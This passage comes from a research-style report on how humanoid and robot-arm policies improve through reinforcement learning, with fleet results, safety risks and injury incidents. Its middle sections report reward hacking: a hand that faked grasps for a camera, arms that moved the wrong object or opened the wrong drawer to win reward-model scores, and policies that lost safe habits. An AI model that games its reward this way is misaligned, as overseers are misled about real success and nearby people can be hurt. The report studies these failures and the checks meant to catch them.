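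In one run, the starting policy had an average reward of about 0.8 at its normal rate of 60 positions a second. When the engineers raised the rate to 75, the reward fell to about 0.4, then recovered to 0.8 with practice. They then raised it to 90, 1.5 times the original rate, and the reward fell and recovered in the same way. The gradual increase matters because the starting policy performed too badly at 90 for RL to reliably improve it.

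#### A frozen policy as a control

In another run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but RL contributed nothing measurable to the increase. Throughout training, Humanoid uses a frozen copy of the starting policy for about 10% of attempts, mixed in with those of the learning policy. The frozen policy's reward rose just as much, because something in the surroundings had made the task easier.

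The company therefore reports every gain as the difference between the two policies over the same period. This is a better test than comparing performance before and after training, because changes in lighting, parts or gripper wear affect both policies. However, running the frozen policy takes up a tenth of the robot's time, and the comparison can't detect very small gains. If the frozen policy succeeds in 75 of 100 attempts, the standard error of its success rate is about 4 percentage points.

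#### Results on three tasks

The robot took steel bearing rings from a bin and put them on a conveyor, handed bottles from a cluttered container to a person, and used both arms to lift large plastic containers called totes.

| | Feeding rings | Handing over bottles | Lifting totes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot time for practice | About 5 days | About 3 days | About 4 days |
| Output per hour | 291 → 412 | Up 85% | 122 → 279 |
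| Success rate | 60% → 67% of picks | 80% → 98% | 77.6% → 98.9% |
| Average duration | 27.2 → 19.5 s per cycle | Down 35% | 22.9 → 12.8 s |

These are large improvements for a few days of practice, but they differ in kind. The ring-feeding robot mainly became faster. It moved about 2.2 rings per cycle both before and after training, so almost all of the 42% gain came from shorter cycles. It still failed a third of its picks and had to retry them. In the other two tasks, the robot became both faster and much more reliable.

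The hourly figures for totes also appear to leave out the time between attempts. At 12.8 seconds each, 281 attempts fit in an hour, and 98.9% of those is 278, almost exactly the reported output. A real workstation would reach that rate only if the next tote were always in place when an attempt ended.

Some of the benefit carried over to things the robot had not practised. Practice with bottles raised the output for snack cans by 40% and for small soft bags by 13%. The bag policy was already fairly good, and picking up a bag takes a technique that the robot can't learn from bottles. In ring feeding, the robot practised only the picking stage but could still do the whole task at the higher speed. The policy that practised with bottles still followed instructions about which arm to use, although its practice had not included them. Long practice had at least one side effect, a slow drift of the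 idle arm, which Humanoid had to correct with an extra term in training.

### Can more robot time bring success to 100%?

The company Humanoid wants its robots to succeed 99.9% of the time, and its engineers believe that more practice on real robots will be enough to achieve this. They base this on a graph of one task practised both in simulation and on the real robot. The simulated robot eventually reaches 100%. The real robot's curve is shorter but matches the simulated one so far, so they expect it to keep doing so.

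The match is useful evidence that the simulator predicts the early stages of learning well, but weak evidence about the last few percent, because the real robot has not yet reached that level. Early failures tend to be common ones, such as a badly timed grasp, and a good simulator will reproduce them. Later failures are more likely to involve a torn bag, a loose gripper pad or a misread sensor. A simulated robot can reach 100% without encountering these problems if nobody included them in the simulator.

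Learning also slows as failures become rarer. At 98.9% success, the tote-lifting robot needs about 9,000 attempts to fail 100 times, which takes 32 hours at its reported pace. At 99.9%, it would need 100,000 attempts, or about 15 days. Those failures may also have many different causes, which would leave the robot with few examples of each. More practice will probably help, but there is no good reason to expect the robot to keep improving at the same rate.

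The remaining failures matter in a factory. At 281 attempts an hour, a robot fails about three times an hour with a 98.9% success rate, and once every three and a half hours with a 99.9% success rate.

Humanoid doesn't give the number of test attempts behind its success rates, and no outside group has checked them. The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026) repeats the results and the extrapolation without an independent test. Near-perfect results are possible on some tasks. Lei reports 900 successes in 900 attempts across seven real-robot tasks, after training that combined demonstrations, RL on recorded attempts and a final period of live practice. But even 900 attempts are too few to establish a success rate of 99.9%.

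### Collective Experience Learning: 96 robots practising together

*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes Collective Experience Learning (CEL), which spreads practice across many robots that share one policy. The robots were AgiBot G2s, which RBTX's *AGIBOT G2 Technical Datasheet* describes as wheeled dual-arm robots, although it also uses the word "humanoid". Each G2 weighs 185 kilograms and has seven joints in each arm (AgiBot, 2025). In the experiments, the policy controlled only the arms and grippers, and all five tasks took place at a table.

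#### Using failures to choose what to imitate

CEL starts with a VLA that has learned from demonstrations and human corrections. The robots then work on their own, and an operator labels each attempt as a success or failure. Unlike RECAP, CEL has no value function and never trains the policy on actions from failed attempts. It uses the failures to decide which parts of the successful attempts deserve more practice:

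1. When an attempt fails, the software takes a clip of up to three seconds from just before the end.
2. It searches the successful attempts of the whole fleet for moments when the camera images and joint positions were similar. A matching moment can be up to twice as long as the clip, because successful robots may have moved more slowly.
3. It selects the ten best matches and extends each by a second in both directions, so that it includes the approach and what came next.
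4. Training then draws on these moments more often, and the policy learns to copy what the successful robots did.

If a robot knocks over the lid while closing a phone box, for example, the policy gets extra training on lids that other robots placed correctly.

The software gives every recorded stretch of movement i a priority, w. After each failure, it updates the priority:

wᵢ ← 0.88wᵢ + mᵢ

Here mᵢ is the total overlap between the stretch and the selected moments. A stretch that lies entirely inside one selected moment has an overlap of 1, and a stretch outside them all has an overlap of 0. New stretches start with a priority of 0.5. After one failure, the priority of a fully matching stretch rises to 1.44 and that of an unrelated one falls to 0.44, so training uses the matching stretch about three times as often. If the same kind of failure stops happening, the extra priority fades.

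The team also worked out mathematically why this focus should help. In a simplified task made of independent stages, the benefit of practising a successful example from one stage grows with the square of that stage's failure rate. An example from a stage that fails 20% of the time helps 100 times as much as one from a stage that fails 2% of the time.

#### What the fleet learned

The team tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. The table gives success rates, with the largest fleet used for each task.

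| Task | Human remote control | Demonstrations only | With human corrections | After CEL | Robots in CEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 90.8% | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 |
| Folding clothes | 82.5% | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 |
| Charging a phone | 71.7% | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 |
| Assembling a stool | 83.3% | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 |
| Packaging a phone | 75.0% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 |

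Phone packaging is the most impressive result because the task has ten steps and takes two to three minutes. The robot has to pass a charger from one gripper to the other, fit several items into a box and close the lid. When people controlled the robot remotely, their individual success rates ranged from 25% to 95%.

The new policies are clearly more reliable than the starting policies, except in flower arranging, where the starting policy had almost no room to improve. They are not necessarily faster, because CEL treats slow and quick successes alike. RECAP and Ascend, by contrast, reward finishing sooner.

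#### Small fleets made the policy worse

The team kept the practice time per robot the same and varied the number of robots. For phone packaging, the results were:

| Robots | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 79.2% |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, practice made performance worse. The same happened with the smallest fleet in all five tasks, although in flower arranging and clothes folding only two or three fewer attempts out of 120 succeeded. The team suggests that a small fleet doesn't collect enough varied successes to match its failures. Larger fleets also collected more data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of extra data. A small fleet that practised for longer might do just as well.

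Success depended heavily on the choice of training examples. With 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7% when failures guided the selection, but 64.2% when training drew equally on all successful moments. The lower rate is well below the starting policy's, so training robots to copy their own successes does not always improve them. Sending new weights to the robots five times as often also reduced success, to 75.0%.

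The paper also reports higher success than RECAP on all five tasks, but this comparison is weak evidence of which algorithm is better. For phone packaging, the team trained its version of RECAP in a single round, on 458 new attempts and 978 older ones, while the 96-robot CEL run collected 9,834 attempts. A fair test would give both methods the same data and let RECAP run for several rounds, as Amin and colleagues did.

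### What people still supply

All three systems reduce the need for skilled operators once practice begins. None of them removes human work altogether.

| | RECAP | KinetIQ Ascend | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Before practice | Before practice | Before practice |
| Corrections | During practice on some tasks | Not part of the method | Before autonomous practice only |
| Success labels | People judge each attempt | Automatic for picking rings | People judge each attempt |
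| Resets | People | A person takes each item in the handover task | People, after each attempt |

CEL needs a lot of help from expert operators before its robots can practise alone. For phone packaging, people helped in 978 recorded attempts and controlled the robot for 58% of the recorded time. Their corrections raised the success rate from 1.7% to 79.2%, a much bigger gain than the fleet's own practice produced afterwards.

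Resetting and labelling also become a large job with 96 robots. During the main run, which lasted just under seven hours excluding the lunch break, the fleet completed 24 attempts a minute. People had to judge each one and lay out the phone, box, charger and manual again. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving. Faults accounted for 1.3% of the fleet's time, so most of the idle time was probably spent waiting for people. Resetting and labelling take less skill than remote control, but the work grows in proportion to the fleet. Lei also identifies resets as a bottleneck.

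Automatic labels can replace some human labelling where a sensor can detect whether the robot has succeeded. Humanoid could label ring picking this way. A neatly folded shirt is harder to recognise automatically, and Amin and colleagues relied on human raters who judged several aspects of quality.

Some tasks reset themselves between attempts. In a factory, the conveyor brings the next part whether or not the robot is learning, and a supervisor is already there to deal with failures. This is one reason companies want robots to keep practising after delivery.

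### Fleets that learn after delivery

Humanoid plans to run the same training loop at customers' sites, using supervisors' interventions as the negative reward described earlier. The company would also store every attempt and use it to train later models. It says it has a deal with the manufacturer Schaeffler to deploy thousands of robots, which could generate a very large amount of experience.

The CEL results support part of this plan by showing that robots can pool their experience and that the resulting policy works on other robots of the same model. Pooling seems important, because when the team trained a phone-charging policy on corrections from just one robot, its success on the two test robots fell from 15.8% to 0.8%. A robot that adapts only to its own workstation could become worse everywhere else.

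CEL's robots practised at a single site, with a dedicated 30-gigabit connection to a data centre that computed every movement. Each phone-packaging attempt produced 1.58 gigabytes of data, and the whole fleet produced about 5 gigabits a second. Humanoid considers it impractical to stream live camera images from hundreds of robots out of a customer's building, so it runs its policy on the robot. Robots trained with RECAP came closer to ordinary work when they assembled boxes for a real factory, but they learned in separate rounds, with people labelling and resetting the attempts. None of the three projects has shown a fleet that keeps improving from paid work alone.

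A customer may also not want a robot to practise during working hours. In Humanoid's example, the reward halved each time the robot moved to a higher speed, and recovered only with further practice. The company could avoid this by having the robot learn only from normal operation, but then it would explore less and improve more slowly.

Interventions are also a less reliable signal than a person's judgement of every attempt. A supervisor may step in when the robot was about to recover, or overlook a part the robot has inserted slightly crooked. As robots improve, each supervisor is likely to watch more of them and miss more such faults. The algorithm would then count bad work as success, and the policy could learn to repeat it.

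## What can go wrong when a robot optimises its own behaviour?

In robotics, self-improvement means that a policy learns from data it produced itself, while the robot's body and task stay the same. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025), for example, an attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and training adjusts the weights of a vision-language-action model (VLA) to raise the success rate. The VLA controls the position and angle of one hand and the opening of its gripper, both before and after training. Many of the problems start with the reward, which people write, because training improves whatever the reward measures and may sacrifice anything else.

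### Behaviour that the reward leaves out

The clearest case on humanoid hardware is the drifting arm that Humanoid had to correct on its two-armed robot. The robot's VLA predicts a two-second "chunk" of movement at a time, but the robot normally carries out only the first 200 milliseconds before switching to a new chunk. It keeps following the old chunk while the computer prepares the new one. To join the two smoothly, the software gives the VLA the part of the old chunk that the robot will carry out in the meantime, called the prefix. During imitation learning, the VLA learned to copy the prefix into the start of the new chunk and continue from there.

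RL gradually destroyed this habit:

1. The reward depended only on movements the robot carried out. The robot never carries out the copied prefix, because it has already made those movements by the time the new chunk is ready. Copying it accurately therefore earned nothing.
2. The policy could raise its reward in the short run by joining chunks less smoothly, so the copies became less accurate.
3. The software took each prefix from the previous prediction. As the predictions drifted, the VLA received prefixes unlike those it had trained on, which made its next predictions worse still.
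4. Joints that were not doing the task, such as those of the idle arm or the torso, slowly wandered.
5. The movements eventually began to oscillate, and training broke down.

Humanoid's engineers fixed the drift by adding a term to the training objective that penalises any chunk that does not begin with its prefix. The term applies to good and bad attempts alike, because chunks should always join smoothly. In a run without the term, the copying error rose and fell with the drift, but the arm stayed in place when the term was included. The engineers had not seen this failure described elsewhere, but they expect it in any RL system that conditions a policy on its own previous plan.

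The success rate alone would probably not have revealed the early drift, because the joints that drifted had no part in the task. But the idle arm could hit a person standing beside the robot as easily as the working arm could. To fix the drift, engineers also had to notice which habit had disappeared. Force poses a similar problem. Humanoid ends an attempt when the force at the wrist passes a limit. The robot learned to trigger this stop less often, but the stop gives it no reason to prefer a gentle push to one just below the limit.

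*A Reach-to-Push Curriculum for Learning Non-Prehensile Loco-Manipulation Across Object Families* (2026) describes a related failure in simulation. A robot learned to push boxes and cylinders to a goal, but often kept pushing and moved them away again. Rewarding it for stopping was not enough, because the policy's commanded speeds were far above the simulator's limit. If the limit is 0.5 metres per second, for example, lowering the command from 3 to 2.8 still produces 0.5, so a small reduction does not increase the reward. The researchers first trained the policy to output the limited values itself, then continued RL with extra rewards for leaving the object at the goal.

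### Earning the reward without doing the task

A reward can also be a poor measure of the intended goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that is supposed to put everything where it belongs but is rewarded for reducing visible clutter. It could earn the reward by hiding things under tables. This mismatch between reward and goal is called reward misspecification, and exploiting it is called reward hacking. Reward hacking resembles model exploitation, except that the error is in the reward rather than in the predicted physics.

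In a well-known early case from simulation, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. An algorithm inferred a reward from their choices, and RL trained a simulated robot hand to earn it. When the task was to grasp an object, the hand learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Dharna and colleagues point out that the evaluators saw the hand from only one viewpoint. People still judge many attempts by real robots, and they can also mistake a lid resting on a box for one that is properly closed.

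Automatic detectors avoid this labour but rely on simple rules. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a detector for a real robot arm. It registers a successful grasp when the gripper is closed and the wrist camera has detected the object for five steps in a row, which takes a sixth of a second at 30 steps a second. The detector then gives the reward and ends the attempt, so a grasp that would have slipped half a second later still counts as a success.

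#### Reward models that accept the wrong object

Many researchers now use learned reward models, which score a video of an attempt against the instruction. *Robometer* (2026) describes training a real Franka arm with one such model, RoboReward, which gives scores from 1 to 5. The task was to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. The software counted a score of 5 as success and ended the attempt. Of the 51 successes that RoboReward reported during training, 45 were false, often because the arm had moved some other object. The robot's real success rate still rose from 20% to 55%, but it reached 85% with the paper's own reward model, Robometer, which reported 18 successes, none of them false.

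RoboReward did not help on a harder task, in which the arm had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The success rate was still 20% after training. The starting policy tended to drop the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the top score. After training, the robot frequently dropped corn into various parts of the dish rack. Each of these rates comes from only 20 test attempts, but the false scores explain the behaviour well.

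Robometer has a less obvious version of the same weakness. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, then ran them on a real Franka arm without further training. It compared Robometer's scores with a reward based on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. The table shows the results on the real arm, with 120 attempts in each row.

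| Reward during training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer with corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer made the robot better at the task but nearly tripled how often it opened the wrong drawer. The wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 percentage points higher than for policies trained on the simulator's record, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 25, so the size of the effect on hardware is uncertain. Luo and colleagues ran far more attempts in simulation and found the same effect with both Robometer and RoboReward.

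#### Why success and failure rose together

The training algorithm rewards high scores but usually discourages the policy from moving too far from its starting behaviour. For an ideal version of this process, Luo and colleagues use a standard formula for how often each outcome c occurs afterwards:

p_new(c) = p_old(c) · E[ e^(r/β) | c ] / E[ e^(r/β) ]

Here r is the score, and β sets how strongly training discourages changes to the policy. The numerator averages over attempts with outcome c, and the denominator over all attempts. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, even if success scores higher.

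In simulation, the starting policy opened the right drawer in 17% of attempts and the wrong one in 14%. Most other attempts achieved little. Robometer's average scores were 0.64 for the right drawer and 0.61 for the wrong one, which leaves an average of about 0.18 for the other attempts. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome and β were 0.5, the formula would raise the right drawer to 30% and the wrong drawer to 23%. Actual training raised them to 27% and 25%. Although Robometer scored the right drawer slightly higher, both outcomes became more common and attempts that did little became less common.

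Developers usually check whether a reward model can distinguish success from failure and whether the success rate rises during training. These checks missed a weakness in the reward model Robometer. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, because most failures were easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

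Luo and colleagues propose a check that developers can do before training. They run the starting policy once, label the attempts, and see whether actions on the wrong object score higher than the attempts they could replace. The check correctly predicted the result in all nine of the team's studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. In one stacking task, the check predicted a problem in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training then raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, while the rate in the other two ended at 0%.

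They fixed this in both tasks by resetting part of the scene before scoring. After each simulated attempt, the software puts every object the instruction does not name back in its original position, then creates new images and scores those. A robot that has opened the wrong drawer appears in these images to have done nothing. The method requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it would not work directly for a robot practising in a warehouse.

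Better reward models may help there. *Dream2Reward* (2026) presents one that learns from successful demonstrations to predict how a scene should change next, then compares this prediction with the actual change. The paper reports less reward hacking and better performance on real robots. Applying Luo and colleagues' check to this model too would be useful, since opening the wrong drawer looks much like opening the right one.

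Humanoid uses a simpler reward that covers little besides completing the task, partly because policies often exploit rewards with many terms. Training then depends on detecting success correctly, and the robot is free to choose its own method.

### Strategies that nobody demonstrated

*SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) gives an example of this freedom. The researchers trained a VLA for a simulated two-armed robot, first on demonstrations and then with RL. One task was to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed the robot grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down, but after RL the robot pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push one object next to another when the demonstrations had shown it lifting the object. The researchers called this shortcut "pushcut".

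The reward explains how pushing could arise. For each starting situation, the policy makes eight attempts, and each gets a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The algorithm calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt succeeds by grasping, another succeeds by pushing and six fail, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Both successful attempts get an advantage of about +1.7, and each failure gets about −0.6. The reward doesn't favour the demonstrated method. If pushing succeeds more often than grasping, it gets a positive advantage more often and gradually replaces grasping.

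The researchers had also removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, partly because it could limit exploration. But the policy still has to succeed occasionally by chance before RL can make a successful method common. When the VLA had no demonstrations of a task and never succeeded at it, its success rate stayed at zero after RL on all five tasks tested. With 1,000 demonstrations of each task, RL raised the average success rate from 28% to 50%.

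Pushcut occurred in simulation, but robots have also shown useful new behaviour on hardware. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 trained to copy demonstrations stopped before a cube was fully in a goal, whereas a policy trained with RL pushed the cube all the way in. RL also produced a policy that turned the robot to look for its target, which nobody had explicitly programmed. Dharna and colleagues argue that such discoveries and reward hacking come from the same process, in which optimisation finds a high-scoring behaviour that people did not expect. That makes it difficult to suppress reward hacking without losing some useful discoveries.

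A robot can learn an effective strategy that the original risk assessment didn't cover. An engineer who assessed the can-moving robot by watching the demonstrations would consider what happens if the gripper drops the can or closes on a finger, and might limit the gripping force. If the robot starts pushing the can instead, the relevant force comes from the whole arm. The can may tip over, knock a glass off the table or trap someone's hand against the pot. Pushing may still be safer overall, because a can that stays on the table can't fall from a height, but the engineer's assessment wouldn't show this because it covered a different movement.

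Even a familiar movement can need a new assessment if RL makes it faster. Humanoid trained its robot to work at 1.5 times its original rate. If an arm moves 1.5 times as fast, it carries 2.25 times as much kinetic energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Unlike pushcut, which nobody chose in advance, this increase was the engineers' choice, so they could assess it beforehand.

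*Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* (Hsu, 2026) attributes the wider difficulty to safety frameworks designed for deterministic robots in controlled environments. In the can example, though, the assessment would be out of date even if the policy were frozen and always pushed the can, so predictability is not quite the issue.

### Losing skills and safe habits

Fine-tuning changes weights that a network also uses for other tasks, so learning one task can erase another, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *SimpleVLA-RL* compared how much forgetting occurs with imitation and with RL. The VLA first learned from one demonstration of each of ten simulated tasks. The researchers then trained it further on nine of the tasks and kept testing it on the tenth.

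Further imitation training on nine tasks raised success on them above 90%, but often ruined performance on a tenth, held-out task. In one set of tasks, success on all three of the held-out tasks tested fell to zero almost immediately. Reinforcement learning achieved similar success on the nine tasks and also improved performance on the held-out ones, in one case from 43% to 72%.

In Humanoid's ring and bottle tasks, a real robot also kept the skills it had not practised. It followed instructions about which arm to use even when the container was beside the other arm. This may be because RL mostly changes how often a policy uses actions it already takes, whereas imitation pulls it towards actions someone else recorded.

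RL can make a robot lose skills it already had. The small humanoid ToddlerBot lost its ability to walk when PPO changed all of its policy's weights. The drifting arm on Humanoid's robot is also a case of forgetting, because the VLA stopped copying the prefix. The same kind of training preserved the robot's ability to choose an arm but not the smooth joins between its movements.

The difference may be whether the habit lowers the reward. Using the instructed arm did not reduce the robot's reward during practice, as far as Humanoid's report shows, whereas breaking the smooth joins raised it in the short run. If this explanation is right, training could weaken some safe habits, because caution takes time. With the discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps a second from the cup example in the first section, waiting one second for a person to pass would reduce the value of a later success by 39%. If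 nobody walks past during training, the reward does nothing to preserve the habit of waiting for people. If people do walk past but only completed tasks are rewarded, training favours a policy that doesn't wait.

This is an inference. These experiments tested whether robots could still complete tasks, but not whether they still slowed down near people or put down a knife before turning round. A robot could lose such a habit after an update and still pass every skill test.

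#### Learning without overwriting the original network

Developers can avoid some forgetting by freezing the large network. In *BEE* (2026), a frozen VLA proposes a short sequence of actions, and a separate policy trained with RL takes the proposal and some of the VLA's internal signals as input and outputs the robot's actions. If this second policy becomes worse, developers can remove it and still have the original VLA. While it is running, however, it can override a cautious proposal, so freezing the VLA preserves the old skills but does not guarantee that the robot will use them.

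*Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) goes further and freezes the entire policy. To teach a real robot a new task, the researchers add ten demonstrations by a human hand to a collection that the policy retrieves from as it works. The network's weights don't change, so it cannot forget in the usual sense. But the robot's behaviour now depends on the collection, so a check that only confirms the weights are unchanged would miss a bad demonstration. Anyone who approves such a robot should therefore control changes to the collection as carefully as changes to the weights.

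### One faulty update on many robots

When robots share a policy, a bad update can make all of them behave dangerously in the same way on the same day, whereas a worn joint affects only one robot. This risk is mainly hypothetical so far, as there seems to be no documented case of a learned update spreading dangerous behaviour through a fleet of humanoids at work.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training improved the shared policy's performance even on two robots that had supplied none of the data. A harmful update could presumably change the behaviour of such robots too.

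In the largest experiment, a fleet of 96 robots had a local fault every 22 minutes on average. The training system restarted the affected robot's software while the others kept collecting data. This works well for a fault that stops one robot, but robots with a bad policy keep running, and the system that distributes improvements would distribute the bad policy too.

Pooling data from a large fleet averages out the robots' random errors, but it may not correct a mistake they all share. If every robot uses a reward model that accepts the wrong drawer, a larger fleet only collects more examples of the same false success. The 96-robot experiment avoided this risk by having people label the results.

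#### How much staged release helps

Developers can freeze the weights, test the new version, install it on a few robots and expand only if nothing goes wrong. If a problem appears, they can return to the previous version. Humanoid's training software lets each robot fetch the latest weights from a server, so a staged release at customers' sites would test new weights before most of the fleet received them.

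This reply is strong for common faults. If an update cut the success rate from 80% to 50%, a few dozen attempts would reveal it. Rare faults are harder to catch. If each robot makes 10,000 movements a day, the figure Rachman and colleagues use, and an update causes one dangerous movement in every million, a fleet of 1,000 robots would average ten dangerous movements a day. The table shows the chance that a week-long trial would produce at least one dangerous movement.

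| Robots in the trial | Movements in a week | Chance of at least one dangerous movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70,000 | 7% |
| 10 | 700,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 7 million | 99.9% |

A trial with ten robots would therefore miss the fault half the time. A trial with 100 would almost certainly produce it, but someone would have to notice it, and the dangerous movement might happen next to a person. Simulation can test many more movements, but it can reveal the fault only if the simulator includes whatever causes it.

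Freezing the weights makes these trials meaningful, because the robots keep running the version that passed. It also limits how quickly a fleet can learn from its work. Freezing does not remove a fault that testing missed, so all 1,000 robots would keep making the same rare mistake until someone traced it to the policy.

What developers measure during a trial matters as much as the trial's size. Humanoid runs a frozen policy alongside the new one, which would quickly reveal a fall in reward. If the reward came from Robometer, this comparison would not flag the policy that opened the wrong drawer more often, because that policy's reward and true success rate both rose. Developers would catch the fault only if they also counted how often the robot opened the wrong drawer.

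## What harm have humanoids done, and was learning the cause?

Between December 2025 and June 2026, humanoids reportedly hurt an engineer, an elderly spectator and two children. Other robots thrashed near people without injuring them, or crashed and broke. No report gives evidence that a robot was learning at the time. Only one lists a control policy as part of the cause, and the robot's operators had run that policy in conditions it could not handle. The known injuries seem to have been fairly minor, but a humanoid can do much more harm.

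### How a humanoid can injure someone

A falling robot releases energy equal to its mass times gravitational acceleration times the distance its centre of mass drops. For a 35-kilogram robot, about the weight of a Unitree G1, and a drop of 0.6 metres, that is 35 × 9.81 × 0.6, or about 206 joules. The head lands fastest, at nearly 6 metres per second if the robot topples stiffly like a pole 1.2 metres long, compared with 3.4 metres per second for an object dropped from 0.6 metres.

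In cadaver experiments, adult skulls have fractured at energies of a few tens of joules. The fall releases several times as much, but only part of it would reach a person, because the floor and the robot's joints absorb some. The damage also depends on the stopping distance, because the average force is the energy divided by that distance. A hard edge that delivers 20 joules to someone's head over 5 millimetres exerts an average force of 4,000 newtons, which can be enough to break a skull. Padding that stretches the same impact over 5 centimetres reduces the average force to 400 newtons.

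The same 35-kilogram robot running at 10 metres per second has 1,750 joules of kinetic energy, more than eight times the energy of the fall.

Even a slow-moving joint can crush a pinched finger, because the finger cannot move away. A joint with a torque of 100 newton-metres presses with 2,000 newtons on a finger trapped 5 centimetres from its axis.

### What injury thresholds cover

The best-known contact limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. For sustained pressure, it allows 140 newtons on the chest or hand, 110 on the abdomen and 65 on the face. For a brief impact, these limits double, except the one for the face. The limits correspond roughly to the onset of pain, so a robot can exceed them without injuring anyone.

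The specification also gives a simple way to turn a force limit into a speed limit, by treating the body part as a spring:

F = v√(μk), with μ = 1 / (1/m_person + 1/m_robot)

Here v is the speed of impact, k is the stiffness of the body part, and the two masses are those that effectively take part in the collision. For the abdomen, the specification uses 40 kilograms and 10 newtons per millimetre. If a robot's kicking leg acts like a mass of 3 kilograms, the force reaches the 220-newton limit for a brief impact at 1.3 metres per second. At 5 metres per second, the force is about 830 newtons.

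The limits assume a single contact with an adult at work. They do not cover children, whose heads may be level with a humanoid's hands, or a robot that falls on someone. They also leave out what happens after the contact. A push well below the chest limit can knock over a frail person, who may then break a hip.

### People whom robots hit

The most widely reported injury happened at an amusement park in China's Xinjiang region. A Unitree G1 was performing martial arts when its spinning kick struck a boy in the stomach. He doubled over and collapsed but was not seriously injured, according to *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026). The kindergarten-age boy had leaned in close to the robot, according to *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* in the Asia Business Daily (Lim, 2026).

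According to the subheading of Prada's article, engineers thought the robot was working "as intended", but the article doesn't identify them. If they were right, the kick was dangerous even though the robot hadn't malfunctioned. Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, also describes the kick as accidental.

Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10-kilogram object. That figure is doubtful, because 100 newtons is roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object at rest, and the force of a kick depends on its speed. The figure may come from confusion with the torque of the robot's joints, which Prada gives as over 100 newton-metres.

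Lim also reports that in March a G1 dancing at a festival in Shanxi province swung its arm and injured a child. Lim dates another incident to the previous May, when a robot at a "Robot Olympics" left its track and hit a spectator.

An AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists two further injuries. The monitor gathers news reports and uses AI to write the summaries. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) covers a December test in which a G1 was imitating movements in real time. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a humanoid that collided with and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. It also mentions a robot from the company XPeng that fell over on stage in Shenzhen.

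In October 2026, by contrast, police in Cologne seized a humanoid that someone had allegedly used to grope a 16-year-old girl, according to CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police*.

### Robots that lost control near people

In February 2025, a Unitree H1 lunged at spectators behind a barrier at a festival in Tianjin. Security staff dragged it back. The organisers called it a "simple robot failure" and said the robot had passed safety tests, according to the Daily Mail's *Chilling moment humanoid robot 'attacks' crowd at Chinese festival* (2025). The newspaper dates the footage to 9 February, while OODA Loop's *Tianjin Robot Incident Raises Alarm Over Public Safety and Robotics* gives 6 February and reports no injuries. The H1 weighs 47 kilograms and is 1.8 metres tall.

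The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes the lunge to a programming or sensor error. But AlterNet's *A robot nearly headbutted a festival spectator in China*, written by robotics researchers, describes a debate over whether the robot had tripped, and notes that people often control such machines remotely.

A video that spread in early May 2025 shows another H1 flailing during a test in China. The robot knocked over the computer that controlled it and stopped only when someone cut the power. The OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025) attributes the incident to badly tuned balance correction. New Atlas suggests that a tether attached to the robot's head may have disturbed its balance and caused violent corrections. heise says the cause was probably an error in the code.

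The tether explanation resembles an incident two months later. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes an H1 that thrashed while hanging from a crane until the crane collapsed, narrowly missing technicians. This appears to be the robot that REK, a fighting-robot company, called DeREK. Its handler, Cix Liv, blamed human error, writing in a post quoted by Futurism that "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Liv welcomed the publicity, asking people to make the video go viral to pay for repairs, but the explanation is technically plausible.

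A Unitree robot also flailed its limbs beside dancers in a Beijing park before the organisers cut its power. UNN's *Chinese Unitree robot attacked dancers during a performance in Beijing* attributes this to an unspecified malfunction.

### Robots that damaged themselves

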